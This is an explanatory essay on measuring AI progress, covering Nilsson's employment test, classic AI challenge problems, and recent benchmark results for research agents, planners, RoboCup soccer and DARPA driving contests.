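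Some evidence suggests that costs affect which jobs people use AI in. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of explaining why workers in some occupations use AI more than others. Exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, accounted for 14 per cent of the variation. An index that also included workers' productivity, pay and the cost of using AI accounted for almost 60 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the second index, because Lindenlaub and colleagues inferred the costs from where people had already adopted AI. Still, the two approaches gave substantially different results for about 30 per cent of workers.

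A separate problem is that counting the cost of adapting a machine to a job makes small occupations seem harder to automate, even when the work itself is no harder. Issues in Science and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work* describes an exercise in which 11 computer scientists judged whether existing techniques could answer questions from an adult literacy test. They allowed for about a year of development by several people, at a cost of up to $1 million. Spending $1 million on a machine to do security guards' work would come to less than a dollar for each guard in the country, while the same spending for geographers would come to more than $700 each.

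### Why a share of tasks is not a share of jobs

Testing a machine on one task is easier than testing it on a whole job. O*NET's *Task Statements*, part of a US government database of occupations, lists 18,838 tasks, or roughly 20 for each occupation it describes in detail. A measurer could test machines on these tasks, but the share of tasks they can do may differ from the share of jobs they can do.

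Suppose that a dispatcher's job consists of 20 tasks and that a machine has a 95 per cent chance of doing each one acceptably. If success at one task has no bearing on success at another, the chance that it does all 20 acceptably is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A machine that is 95 per cent reliable at each task would therefore do all of them acceptably only about 36 per cent of the time. To do so 95 per cent of the time, it would need to be about 99.7 per cent reliable at each task. The list separates core tasks from supplemental ones, which are less relevant or less important, and a lenient measurer could ignore the supplemental tasks. If 15 of the dispatcher's tasks were core, a machine that is 95 per cent reliable at each would do all 15 acceptably about 46 per cent of the time.

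A similar gap appears when a machine can always do some tasks and never do others. Suppose an economy has 1,000 jobs of 20 tasks each, and machines can do 19,000 of the 20,000 tasks, or 95 per cent. If each job contains one of the 1,000 remaining tasks, machines can't do any job completely. If they make up all the tasks in 50 jobs, machines can do the other 950 jobs. If they are scattered at random, machines can do about 360. The share of jobs that machines can do could therefore be anything from 0 to 95 per cent, depending on how the remaining tasks are distributed.

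The calculation for the dispatcher assumes that errors on different tasks are independent, but real tasks are often related. A machine that misunderstands a city's one-way system may get several of the dispatcher's tasks wrong on the same day. For the same average error rate, this clustering makes a day without errors more likely.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured this bunching in language models' step-by-step reasoning. Models made an error 3.1 per cent of the time after a correct step and 8.9 per cent of the time after a wrong one. At those rates, a model has about a 53 per cent chance of completing 20 steps without error, compared with 51 per cent if errors were equally frequent but independent, so assuming independence is a reasonable approximation in this case.

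Independence can be a very bad assumption elsewhere. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on long sequences of requests to software services, in which later tasks depended on earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at 94.9 per cent of the tasks when it did them separately, almost exactly the rate in the dispatcher example. If successes were independent, it would complete a chain of 20 tasks about 35 per cent of the time, but it did so 72.7 per cent of the time. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which checked the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, but not every step. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes another part to real competence.

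Employers often judge work by its result. A customer whose parcel arrives on time doesn't care that the dispatcher first sent the van down the wrong street. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a machine can recover from an error and still succeed, which simply multiplying the test results ignores. But it also cites a study of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes, and a single early mistake was often enough to make the whole run fail. A task can also be harder in the middle of a working day than in a test, because the machine has to keep track of everything that has already happened. In that case, multiplying the test results gives too high a figure.

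Economists have applied the same arithmetic to the quality of a product. In an "O-ring" model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*, a product's quality is found by multiplying the qualities of all the tasks that go into it, so one bad task can ruin the product. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that when tasks depend on one another in this way, adding up the risk of automation task by task will overstate how many workers lose their jobs. A worker who hands some tasks to a machine can spend more time on the rest and do them better. The worker's income may even rise, because the remaining tasks now limit the value of everything the machine does.

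The order of tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI might do the middle three steps in a row, with the data scientist checking only the report. Checking it takes the same effort however many steps came before, so a firm may give AI a step that a person would do better, to avoid another check. If the steps suited to AI were scattered through the job, the data scientist would have to check each one.

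Demirer and colleagues found that, in real use, AI did tend to carry out neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI did fewer of those steps when they were scattered. A language model supplied the order of steps in their main occupational data, but they found similar patterns in business processes that practitioners had documented. In their example, AI does 60 per cent of the data scientist's job by task share, but the job adds nothing to the score on Nilsson's measure because a person still has to define the question, check the report and present it.

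### The moving denominator

The denominator of the fraction changes over time as old occupations shrink and new ones appear. Two centuries ago, according to Issues in Science and Technology, roughly 80 per cent of the workforce was in agriculture. Machines took over many farm tasks, workers moved into other jobs, and only a few per cent of workers are now on farms.

Suppose machines could now do every farm job and no others. On a list of jobs from two centuries ago, weighted by how many people did each job then, they would score about 80 per cent. On a current list, they would score 3 per cent, the share of workers now in farming. Neither figure is a historical estimate, because real farm machinery mostly needed people to run it. But the example shows how machines could transform most of the work people once did and still score very low on a current list.

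Adding new jobs raises the score if machines can do a larger share of them than of the old jobs, and lowers it if they can do a smaller share. Nilsson expected machines to be capable of many of the new jobs too. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* reviews economic work that instead emphasises how new tasks can raise demand for labour where people have an advantage over machines. If new work tends to appear where machines are weak, the score on an up-to-date list of jobs could stay low for a long time even as machines steadily improve.

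Jobs also change while keeping the same name. After power looms arrived, many people still worked as weavers, but they spent more of their time minding several looms and fixing faults. A frozen list would need a description of each job as well as its title. Without descriptions, someone might test a machine on hand weaving one decade and on loom maintenance the next, and record both results under "weaver".

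AI could lead firms to regroup tasks into different jobs without automating any of them. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that this could happen if AI only reduced the information that people lose when they hand work to one another. If a courier firm merged its dispatcher and customer service jobs for this reason, the number of job titles would fall even though machines had learned to do neither job. Demirer and colleagues find that AI could make jobs either broader or narrower. When AI takes over skilled steps, hiring one person for a broad job becomes cheaper, but dividing the work among several people may also become cheaper.

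A list of jobs frozen at a stated date, along with their descriptions and weights, is better for tracking progress because the score can change only when the machines or the judges change. Its weakness is that more of the jobs on it become obsolete over time, such as making buggy whips, Nilsson's example. A current list is better for measuring how much of today's work machines could do. Statisticians face a similar choice when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods, and they update the basket from time to time. Whoever runs the employment test could also update the list periodically, and report scores for both the old and new lists in the year of the change.

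Another drawback of weighting a current list by workers is that jobs machines have completely taken over get zero weight, because nobody is employed in them. For example, people once worked doing calculations by hand for observatories and armies. That job would add nothing to the score today, even though it is one of the clearest cases of a job taken over by machines.

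## Which challenge problems were proposed, and what makes a good one?

Nilsson's employment test covers more than a thousand jobs, while other researchers tried to steer the field with a few challenge problems, each small enough to work on directly but hard enough to require new ideas. Two well-known lists of such problems came out before Nilsson's test.

### Two early lists

Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the first list of challenge problems in his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published as *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 1988). He allowed about thirty years for solving them. After that period, Mani (2021) assessed researchers' progress in *Artificial Intelligence’s Grand Challenges*.

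| Challenge | What success would involve | Mani's verdict in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess machine | Beating the reigning world champion | Done in 1997 |
| Mathematical discovery | Finding a major new result | Minor discoveries only |
| Translating telephone | Interpreting between two speakers as they talk | Mostly done |
| Accident-avoiding car | Cutting the rate of road deaths by 80 to 90 per cent | More than half done |
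| Self-organizing system | Reading a first-year physics textbook and answering questions on it, or assembling an appliance after watching a mechanic | Moderate progress |
| Self-replicating system | Building a factory in space from local materials and a small starting set of tools | A little progress |

The chess machine took less than ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using a database of grandmaster games and purpose-built chips that searched huge numbers of positions. These methods were of little use for reading a physics textbook. Mani's verdict on mathematics is out of date because AI has since proved several famous conjectures.

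It is harder to judge whether the car challenge was met. In his lecture *Grand Challenges of AI* (2019), Reddy defined a grand challenge as a research effort with "distinct metrics". He considered the car challenge decided in 2005, when five driverless vehicles finished an off-road race. But Mani reports that Reddy's original goal was to reduce road deaths. American deaths per mile driven fell by 51 per cent between 1988 and 2018, partly because of airbags, seat belts and less drink-driving. So the challenge either ended after 17 years or was still unfinished after 30, depending on the measure.

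Mani proposed new challenges for the 2020s, and some of them are close to paid jobs. One is a nursing home where robots and other smart equipment do 90 per cent of the care. Another is a machine that successfully argues a case before a judge.

The second early list came from "Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence", a panel at the AAAI's 1996 conference. Its members were Bart Selman, Rodney Brooks, Thomas Dean, Eric Horvitz, Tom Mitchell and Nilsson. They looked for concrete problems that researchers had a good chance of solving within five to ten years, a much shorter horizon than Reddy's. Nilsson proposed his office errand robot. Since nobody could list its chores in advance, engineers couldn't write a special-purpose program for each one.

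### Three challenges in reading, writing and school

Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, published "If Not Turing's Test, Then What?" in the same issue of *AI Magazine* as Nilsson's employment test. Like Whitby, he objected that builders don't learn what to fix when their machine fails the Turing test. He asked which features of a challenge lead researchers to build better machines, using four examples: robot soccer, Handy Andy, never-ending language learning and the virtual third grader.

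The Handy Andy challenge is to produce a five-page report on any subject. It is named after a student in a news story who wrote other students' term papers for up to $25 a page. Cohen imagined a contest between programs and invited people, with separate leagues, some for children. Everyone would write three essays in about three hours with access to the web, and education professionals would help design the subjects and score the results. A contestant might have to write about Jane Austen's poetry, how to buy penny stocks or why the druids wore woad.

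Cohen expected the first programs to understand the question poorly and to paste their reports together from web pages. Later ones might ask the user what the question meant and give the report some structure, and original writing would come last.

Murray Burke of DARPA, the American military's research agency, proposed never-ending language learning in 2002. A machine would learn to read and gain knowledge by reading, with progress in each helping the other. The idea went back to a 1987 paper by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who predicted that once a program knew enough to read by itself, it would "go critical" and quickly master the world's knowledge.

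Cohen liked this challenge because it would test two scientific hypotheses. The first was that researchers already understood the meaning of a core of English well enough for a machine to learn the rest of the language from it. The second was that a machine can learn enough new concepts by reading to keep the process going. Some people doubted the second because they thought that concepts get their meaning from contact with the physical world, and that reading can't replace this contact.

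The virtual third grader is a machine that can do what American schools expect of a child of eight or nine. David Gunning, also of DARPA, had suggested replacing the Turing test with a "cognitive decathlon" of the abilities a machine would need to pass it. Cohen thought primary school was a good place to look for them. His table, for which he thanked Carole Beal, has twelve skills:

- understand and follow instructions
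- communicate in natural language, for example in a dialogue
- learn and carry out procedures, such as long division
- read for content and get the main points of a story
- learn by being told, for example that life was hard for the pioneers
- make common-sense inferences, such as that few people wanted to be pioneers, and learn from them
- understand and solve story problems in mathematics
- master many facts and use them to answer questions
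- prioritize, for example by choosing one book over another
- explain something, such as why plants need light
- make a convincing argument, such as why recess should be longer
- make up and write a story on a set subject

Scoring some of these problems involves judgement. For example, Cohen's daughter wrote a school letter asking Disney to stop letting knights kill the dragons in its films. A marker can check that she took a position and gave reasons, and can add points for tact, but can't measure how convincing the letter is.

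### Cohen's criteria

Cohen presented his criteria as conjectures that later experience could prove wrong. The first was that a challenge should have a simple success condition. Any child can tell which robots won a soccer match, but Reddy and Mani disagreed about whether researchers had built the accident-avoiding car.

Scoring should also be diagnostic, so that the builders learn what worked and what didn't. Cohen preferred scores that a computer could calculate, because machine translation researchers became much more productive once they could score their systems automatically, sometimes every day. Handy Andy and the third grader's letter were hard to score this way, because a program in 2005 could count the spelling mistakes in an essay but couldn't judge its argument.

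Difficulty should rise in steps, each only slightly out of reach. Cohen suggested running a challenge every few weeks or months and changing the rules about as often, in a way that let researchers build on earlier work. He also wanted them to start with the technology they already had. Researchers who wait for a prerequisite, such as a complete store of common-sense knowledge, usually can't predict when it will arrive.

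A challenge should be easy for new teams to join. The first small soccer robots played on an ordinary ping-pong table, so nobody had to build a special pitch, and teams without robots could enter a simulation league. Cohen thought all entrants should share their technology so that newcomers could start from the previous year's best system.

A good challenge gives a machine enough room to make mistakes that reveal what it doesn't understand, so Handy Andy has to write five pages. Three or ten would also do, but a one-sentence answer might not show whether the program had understood anything.

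Cohen's last criterion, which he expected to be more controversial, put universal coverage before quality. He would rather have poor reports on every subject than excellent ones on a few. He called a program that plays brilliant chess "History!" and one that plays any two-person strategy game badly "A good start!"

This criterion reflected Cohen's preference for a developmental strategy, in which a system does the whole task from the beginning and gradually gets better at it. The usual strategy is to divide and conquer, which means splitting a problem into parts, solving each well, and joining them together. Children do many things badly, but they are complete agents at every age. Robot soccer teams likewise played full matches from their first year, however poorly. Cohen thought that if the organizers had begun with separate contests in vision, navigation, communication and control, people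 would probably still be waiting to see a whole team play. He granted that divide and conquer had succeeded in many sciences, but fifty years of AI made him doubt that a program that wrote a tiny range of reports very well would ever grow into one that could write any report.

### Handy Andy in 2026

Programs called deep research agents can now search the web and write a cited report on almost any subject, which largely meets Cohen's requirement of universal coverage. Report quality is also easier to measure than it was in 2005, partly because language models can grade reports.

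In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 16 agents 144 research questions from 24 domains. For each question, they used Wikipedia to build a hidden tree of related topics, then scored each report for breadth across the main branches and depth along them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, with 53 per cent for breadth, 62 for depth and 57 overall. These scores don't necessarily mean the reports were poor, because each question came with about 300 relationships to cover, and a good five-page report would leave many of them out.

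Comparing agents' work with finished articles gives similar results. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents write about the subjects of 100 recent Wikipedia articles that had passed the site's "Good Article" review. A language model preferred the work of Google's Gemini 3 Pro agent to the original in 58 per cent of its judgements about writing, coverage and neutrality. The judge was also a Google model, which may have helped the agent. No agent included more than 31 per cent of the facts in the Wikipedia articles. In an article on parasitic ants, the agents handled general definitions well but missed exact figures, such as gene counts.

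Agents often cite pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that links from the leading models worked at least 94 per cent of the time, but the linked pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims, depending on the model. Longer research made this worse. When they raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

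Their strict method counted uncertain cases as failures and applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions another benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 per cent, and a third on which the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the test, but a reader who wants to rely on one of these reports still has to check it.

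The closest thing to a teacher's grade comes from Bill Adair, a journalism professor at Duke University, who read the articles about himself in Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), he wrote that he would give a student a D for such work. One article confused him with a minor-league baseball player. The other was 5,600 words long, contained 32 errors and explained the rating scale of his fact-checking site eight times. Wikipedia's article about him had 700 words and no errors. Adair still thought the AI was good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. This is one professor's view of one product, but the work he describes matches the crummy report on any subject that Cohen was prepared to accept.

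### Reading without end, and third grade

Carnegie Mellon researchers built the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which started in 2010, for Burke's challenge. According to *Efficient Inference and Learning in a Large Knowledge Base* (2014), they gave it hundreds of categories, such as athlete and beverage, and relations between them, with 10 to 20 examples of each. NELL also had 500 million web pages and could make 100,000 Google searches a day.

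NELL ran around the clock, extracting facts and retraining itself. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) explains that its thousands of learning tasks supported one another. If NELL extracted from a sentence that Paris is the capital of France, and then extracted the same fact from a table, its confidence in that fact increased. After some years it had more than 50 million beliefs, according to *Never-ending Learning of User Interfaces* (2023). These were hypotheses, which people helped validate.

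NELL was a poor test of Burke's hypotheses because its designers supplied the categories by hand. Language models provide better evidence, since they learn by predicting the next piece of text, without a hand-made list of concepts, and come to understand much of what they read. This strongly supports the hypothesis that a machine can learn what it needs from text. It provides little evidence for the other hypothesis, because nobody began by giving the models the meaning of a core of English.

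The never-ending part has proved harder. A system that keeps learning has to take in new material without losing what it already knows, and as of *Drinking from a Firehose* (2020), researchers were still looking for a good way to test language models on this. A partial version of Burke's loop now exists. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes how engineers at the Chinese company Meituan record their research agents planning, reading and writing, then train their general models on the records. The agents' reading thus helps to produce models that read better. But the engineers choose and filter the records and train in stages, so the models do not simply learn as they go.

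Machines reached school level unevenly. In 2019 Aristo, a system built by the Allen Institute for AI, scored 90.7 per cent on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams from New York's eighth-grade science exam. A machine could do well on such questions yet lack several skills of Cohen's third-grade pupil, such as writing a letter.

Machines can now write the letter too. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three university students marked Korean essays by pupils and by four language models that were already old by 2026. The models averaged 72 points out of 100 and the pupils 53, with the widest gap at elementary level. Spelling and a suitably formal style accounted for almost half the difference. The pupils did better on creativity of content and natural phrasing, though agreement between the markers was poor on both. The study used only six pupils' essays,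 so its estimate of the gap is unreliable.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that researchers in Estonia had GPT-4.1 write 20 school-leaving essays, and a GPT model gave 19 of them full marks. The grading model gave real pupils only 18 points out of 27 on average, even though it scored them higher than human graders did.

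Learning by being told is probably the least settled of Cohen's twelve skills. A child who hears on Monday that life was hard for the pioneers will usually know it on Friday. A language model can use the same fact at once, but it can still use it on Friday only if someone has stored the conversation or retrained the model. Nilsson's educable system would need this skill more than any other on the list.

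### Did breadth come first?

For language, Cohen seems to have been right to put breadth before quality. Early language models could write about almost anything, but clumsily, and their successors do it fairly well. Researchers did not get there by perfecting a program for one subject, such as Jane Austen, and then adding others, such as penny stocks.

Aristo's history offers a small test of the two strategies. In Reddy's breakdown, methods that searched for relevant text scored 58.1 per cent on the science exam. Adding specialized reasoning programs for particular kinds of question raised the score to 72.2 per cent, and large language models, trained on text about all sorts of subjects, then raised it to 90.7 per cent. The language models produced the larger gain even though they were not designed for science exams, but the comparison is imperfect because they came last and built on the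 earlier methods.

*Efficient Induction of Language Models Via Probabilistic Concept Formation* (2022) describes the common practice of training a large model on general text and then tuning it for a particular domain, which spreads the cost of training over many uses. The paper favours a different approach and suggests that in some domains more specialized data might help more than a pre-trained model.

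The case for the rest of Cohen's developmental strategy is weaker. Language models got their breadth from one narrow, automatically scored task, predicting what comes next in a huge collection of text. No Handy Andy contest drew researchers to that task. The models did not develop as complete agents, as children do, and they lacked many abilities that children have in crude form from the start, such as picking up a cup.

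Divide and conquer has also returned in systems that write reports. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a system in which separate agents plan a report, research its sections in parallel and edit the result. The system scored 55 on a benchmark where 50 means as good as a strong reference report. Dividing the work is easier when a general language model can do every part of it. Cohen objected to building the parts first and hoping they would eventually add up to something general, and the history of language systems supports him on that point.

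### Scoring the employment test

The employment test meets some of Cohen's criteria much better than others. Its success condition is easy to state, but the score depends heavily on the chosen acceptability threshold.

Cohen compared failing the Turing test to failing a job interview and getting a rejection letter that gives no reasons. A machine's failure as a paralegal would be about as uninformative, unless the judges reported on each task separately. The list of jobs still shows which jobs a machine can't do, and the jobs vary enough in difficulty to make a graduated series, though Nilsson didn't put them in order.

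The effort and expense of entering are a serious problem for the employment test. A student could enter a program in a proofreading challenge, but nobody could try a machine in 1,500 jobs every few weeks. Muehlhauser's vocational exams would reduce the effort and expense, but they would also give the machine fewer chances to fail than a month at a hotel reception desk.

Nilsson's educable system is the sort of machine Cohen hoped for, broad from the start and improving with instruction. But Nilsson's measure, the fraction of jobs a machine can do acceptably, doesn't reward coverage before quality, because it gives no credit for work below the threshold. A system that did all 1,500 jobs badly would score zero, lower than a program that could only proofread but did it well. Partial credit would reverse the order. If judges accepted a tenth of the first system's work in every job, it would score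 10 per cent, against less than 0.1 per cent for the proofreading program.

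## What became of the challenges in planning and robotics?

Some challenge problems are now old enough to compare what researchers hoped for with what happened. Four well-known ones involve planning; soccer; driving and disaster work; and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. They test abilities that many jobs on Nilsson's list require. A convention planner has to put hundreds of steps in a workable order, and a housekeeping cleaner has to navigate unfamiliar rooms.

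### Planning

Researchers in automated planning write programs, called planners, that find a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of possible actions and a goal. A state is a set of facts about the world. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. If the preconditions of action $a$ hold in state $s$, taking the action leads to the new state

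$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

Here $\text{del}(a)$ is the set of facts that the action makes false, and $\text{add}(a)$ is the set of facts it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where every fact in the goal is true.

Suppose blocks A and B are on a table and block C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can move one block at a time, as long as that block has nothing on top of it. Moving C to the table makes "C is on A" false and makes "C is on the table" and "A is clear" true. The shortest plan is to move C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

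A planner that works on one half of the goal at a time fails even on this problem. If it starts by putting B on C, A ends up at the bottom of the pile. If it clears A and puts it on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B. Problems with more blocks soon become too big to solve by trying everything, since three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways and ten in almost 59 million.

The International Planning Competition, which began in 1998, gives planning programs problems written in a shared formal language. One file describes a kind of problem, such as delivering packages by truck, and another gives the particular trucks, packages and destinations. A planner has to handle kinds of problem that its programmers have never seen. Because the problems and plans are written formally, a program can check each plan step by step.

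In 2023, the competition's three main tracks scored planners differently:

- In the optimal track, a planner got one point for each problem it solved with the cheapest possible plan in 30 minutes.
- In the satisficing track, any valid plan counted, but cheaper plans scored more. A planner got $C^*/C$, where $C$ is the cost of its plan and $C^*$ the cost of a good reference plan. A plan that cost 20 when the reference cost 15 scored 0.75.
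- In the agile track, only speed mattered. A planner got a full point for a solution within one second and $1 - \log t / \log 300$ for one that took $t$ seconds, up to five minutes. A solution after 17 seconds was worth about half a point.

Language models used to be very bad at these problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several models 360 new problems of eight kinds used in the 2023 competition, some with hundreds of blocks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245. Scorpion Maidu, the planner that won the satisficing track in 2023, solved 234.

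Each model had one attempt per problem and could not use other software. The planners had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many of the 45 problems of each kind they solved. For the last column, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name in the problems with random letters.

| Kind of problem | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, names scrambled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
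| Stacking blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Delivering packages | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Pushing boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Running a lift | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Coordinating planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| **Total** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **231** |

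Gemini's lead depends on the mix of problems. It did best where the same few actions repeat many times, as in making sandwiches, but solved only about half as many rover problems as the planner Scorpion Maidu. Without the sandwich problems, Scorpion Maidu would have won 211 to 201. The employment test has the same weakness, since a different list of jobs can change which machine comes out ahead.

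Scrambling the names makes no difference to a planner, which treats them as arbitrary labels. With scrambled names, GPT-5 solved 152 problems instead of 205, while Gemini solved only 14 fewer. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar puzzles in its training. But on the four kinds it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than before, so memory of familiar puzzles can't explain most of its success.

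The planners still have two large advantages. They typically solve a problem in seconds on one processor core, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. They can also guarantee that a plan is optimal, which Corrêa and colleagues think no purely generative method can yet do.

These results support Nilsson's preference for general systems over special-purpose programs. Gemini was not built mainly to stack blocks or run lifts, yet it matched programs that specialists had refined over decades. However, both the planners and the models received complete formal descriptions of the problems, which a dispatcher seldom gets. Someone has to notice that a closed bridge matters, and that a customer who asked for delivery "after lunch" probably doesn't mean nine in the evening. Language models may well be better than planners at noticing such things, but the experiment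 didn't test this.

### Robot soccer

In the blocks example, nothing moves unless the planner moves it, every action succeeds, and the planner has the location of every object. Alan Mackworth, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed robot soccer in the early 1990s to challenge assumptions like these. On a soccer pitch, the ball keeps rolling while a robot plans its next move, opponents get in the way, and no player can see everything.

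RoboCup, the main robot soccer competition, began in 1997. According to *RoboCup 2014 Humanoid League*, the competition's ultimate goal is for fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the winners of the most recent World Cup by the middle of this century, under FIFA's official rules. Scoring is the same as in human soccer. The organisers make the game harder as the robots improve. By 2005, for example, they had stopped putting special lights over the pitches.

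Humanoid robots joined RoboCup in 2002 with a few limited challenges, including penalty kicks. Scientific American's *Human-Free Kick* (2002) describes a Japanese robot approaching the ball "step by agonizingly slow step" before nudging it past a wobbling goalkeeper from New Zealand. By 2025, according to RoboCup trustee Alessandra Rossi in Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026), the largest humanoids were playing three a side instead of two, and no longer had a person walking behind each of them to catch them. Rossi also played in a match that year between people and the winning humanoid team. The people won, though she found the robots surprisingly fast.

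In 2026 RoboCup merged two of its leagues into a new Humanoid Soccer League and introduced pitches of up to 308 square metres. B-Human, a team from Bremen, won all eight of its matches in the middle division, scoring 9.2 goals a game and conceding 0.4, according to DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026). It then beat a team from Leipzig 4–0 in the first match with eleven humanoids on each side. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls the match a "major milestone" toward its 2050 goal.

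The match was still far from a World Cup final. It lasted only one half, and even the largest pitch has about 4 per cent of the area of a standard international one. Robots have had some success against people in parts of the game. Tageblatt's *Studie* (2026) reports that a robot trained in simulation could track a moving ball, shoot from different directions and score against a human goalkeeper. But a lone goalkeeper is much easier to beat than a defence that can tackle the robot.

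The University of Texas team came fourth of 22 in its division, but its robots kept trying to pass free kicks to a teammate when none was on the pitch, as UT Austin (2026) reports. The pitch was larger and more open than the one at home, which made it harder for the robots to find the ball and work out where they were. The team also had to borrow a third robot, which had different cameras and software versions. The team spent much of the first two days adapting to this robot and to the new pitch, whereas a human player might get used to a new ground in a few minutes.

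### Do contests reward engineering more than science?

Critics have long complained that robot soccer rewards clever engineering more than scientific research. A team can win by tuning its robots for one pitch and one set of rules without learning anything that applies elsewhere, and other researchers can't tell from the score why it won.

B-Human's own account gives the critics some support. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue et al., 2026) describes a system of well over 100 components, each of which solves part of the problem. One component estimates the robot's position on the pitch. The team had not systematically checked its accuracy against an external tracking system, but judged from recordings and match videos that the error was usually under 10 centimetres. That was accurate enough for the team to win every tournament it entered in 2026, but a scientist would need the measurement to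 know how well the method worked.

RoboCup's organisers reply that soccer raises real research problems and that the solutions are useful elsewhere. Rossi makes this argument in the Robohub interview, noting that soccer combines movement, communication and strategy. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (2025), a paper by RoboCup participants, argues similarly that a match requires a robot to see, walk, plan and decide without help for a long time, unlike the short, partly scripted tasks that humanoids often perform. RoboCup also encourages teams to publish their methods and holds a symposium for them.

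For example, when the B-Human team changes formation, each robot has to work out which player should go to which position. A good assignment makes the longest walk as short as possible, then the second longest, and so on. With ten players besides the goalkeeper, there are $10!$, or about 3.6 million, possible assignments. Comparing them all took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer, too long for robots that update their decisions 60 times a second.

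Hasselbring and colleagues used a faster method from earlier research. It sorts all the possible walks from shortest to longest and gives the walk in place $k$ a cost of $2^k$. Each cost is then larger than all the smaller ones put together:

$$2^k > 2^{k-1} + 2^{k-2} + \dots + 2 + 1$$

The assignment with the lowest total cost therefore always keeps the longest walk as short as possible. A standard algorithm can find it roughly 7,000 times faster than trying every combination. The method isn't specific to soccer. A courier firm could use it to send ten vans to ten depots so that the last van arrives as early as possible.

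The organisation of the team's behaviour also resembles systems used more than 20 years ago in RoboCup's simulation and small-robot leagues. Those leagues let researchers work on teamwork long before humanoid robots could walk well enough to need it. This supports the organisers' case, though most of the ideas passed from one kind of robot soccer to another.

Shared hardware may make the contests more scientific. More than 70 per cent of the teams at RoboCup 2026 used robots from the Chinese company Booster Robotics (Atlas News, 2026). *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title as embodied AI in sports draws* (Jiang, 2026) reports the company's claim that teams could now concentrate on vision, decisions and teamwork instead of building robots. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but when two teams use the same robot, a difference in their results must come mainly from the software.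 B-Human's opponents in the middle division all had the same model as B-Human, and many used the walking and kicking routines that came with it. B-Human trained its own, which DFKI says gave it a decisive advantage. A match still can't show how much of a 6–0 win came from better kicking and how much from better passing. To find that out, the team would have to play with one component changed at a time.

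### From desert races to driverless taxis

DARPA used prize money to attract teams to its contests. It set tasks that no machine could do when it announced them.

| Contest | Task | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | Drive 142 miles of desert without a driver | Fastest to finish within ten hours | Nobody finished; the best vehicle went about 7 miles |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | Drive 132 miles of desert | Fastest to finish within ten hours | Five finished, four of them in time; Stanford's Stanley won in just under seven hours |
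| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Drive about 60 miles on streets with other traffic | Time, and compliance with traffic law | Six finished; Carnegie Mellon's Boss won |
| Robotics Challenge finals, 2015 | Do eight tasks at a mock disaster site | One point per task within an hour, with ties decided by time | Three teams scored eight; South Korea's KAIST won in under 45 minutes |

The jump from 7 miles to 132 in eighteen months is one of the best examples of a contest speeding up research. But in 2005 DARPA gave the teams the route as a list of coordinates and paused vehicles to keep them apart, so Stanley showed that a machine could follow a rough track for hours without having to share the road. The Urban Challenge added moving traffic, but no pedestrians or traffic lights.

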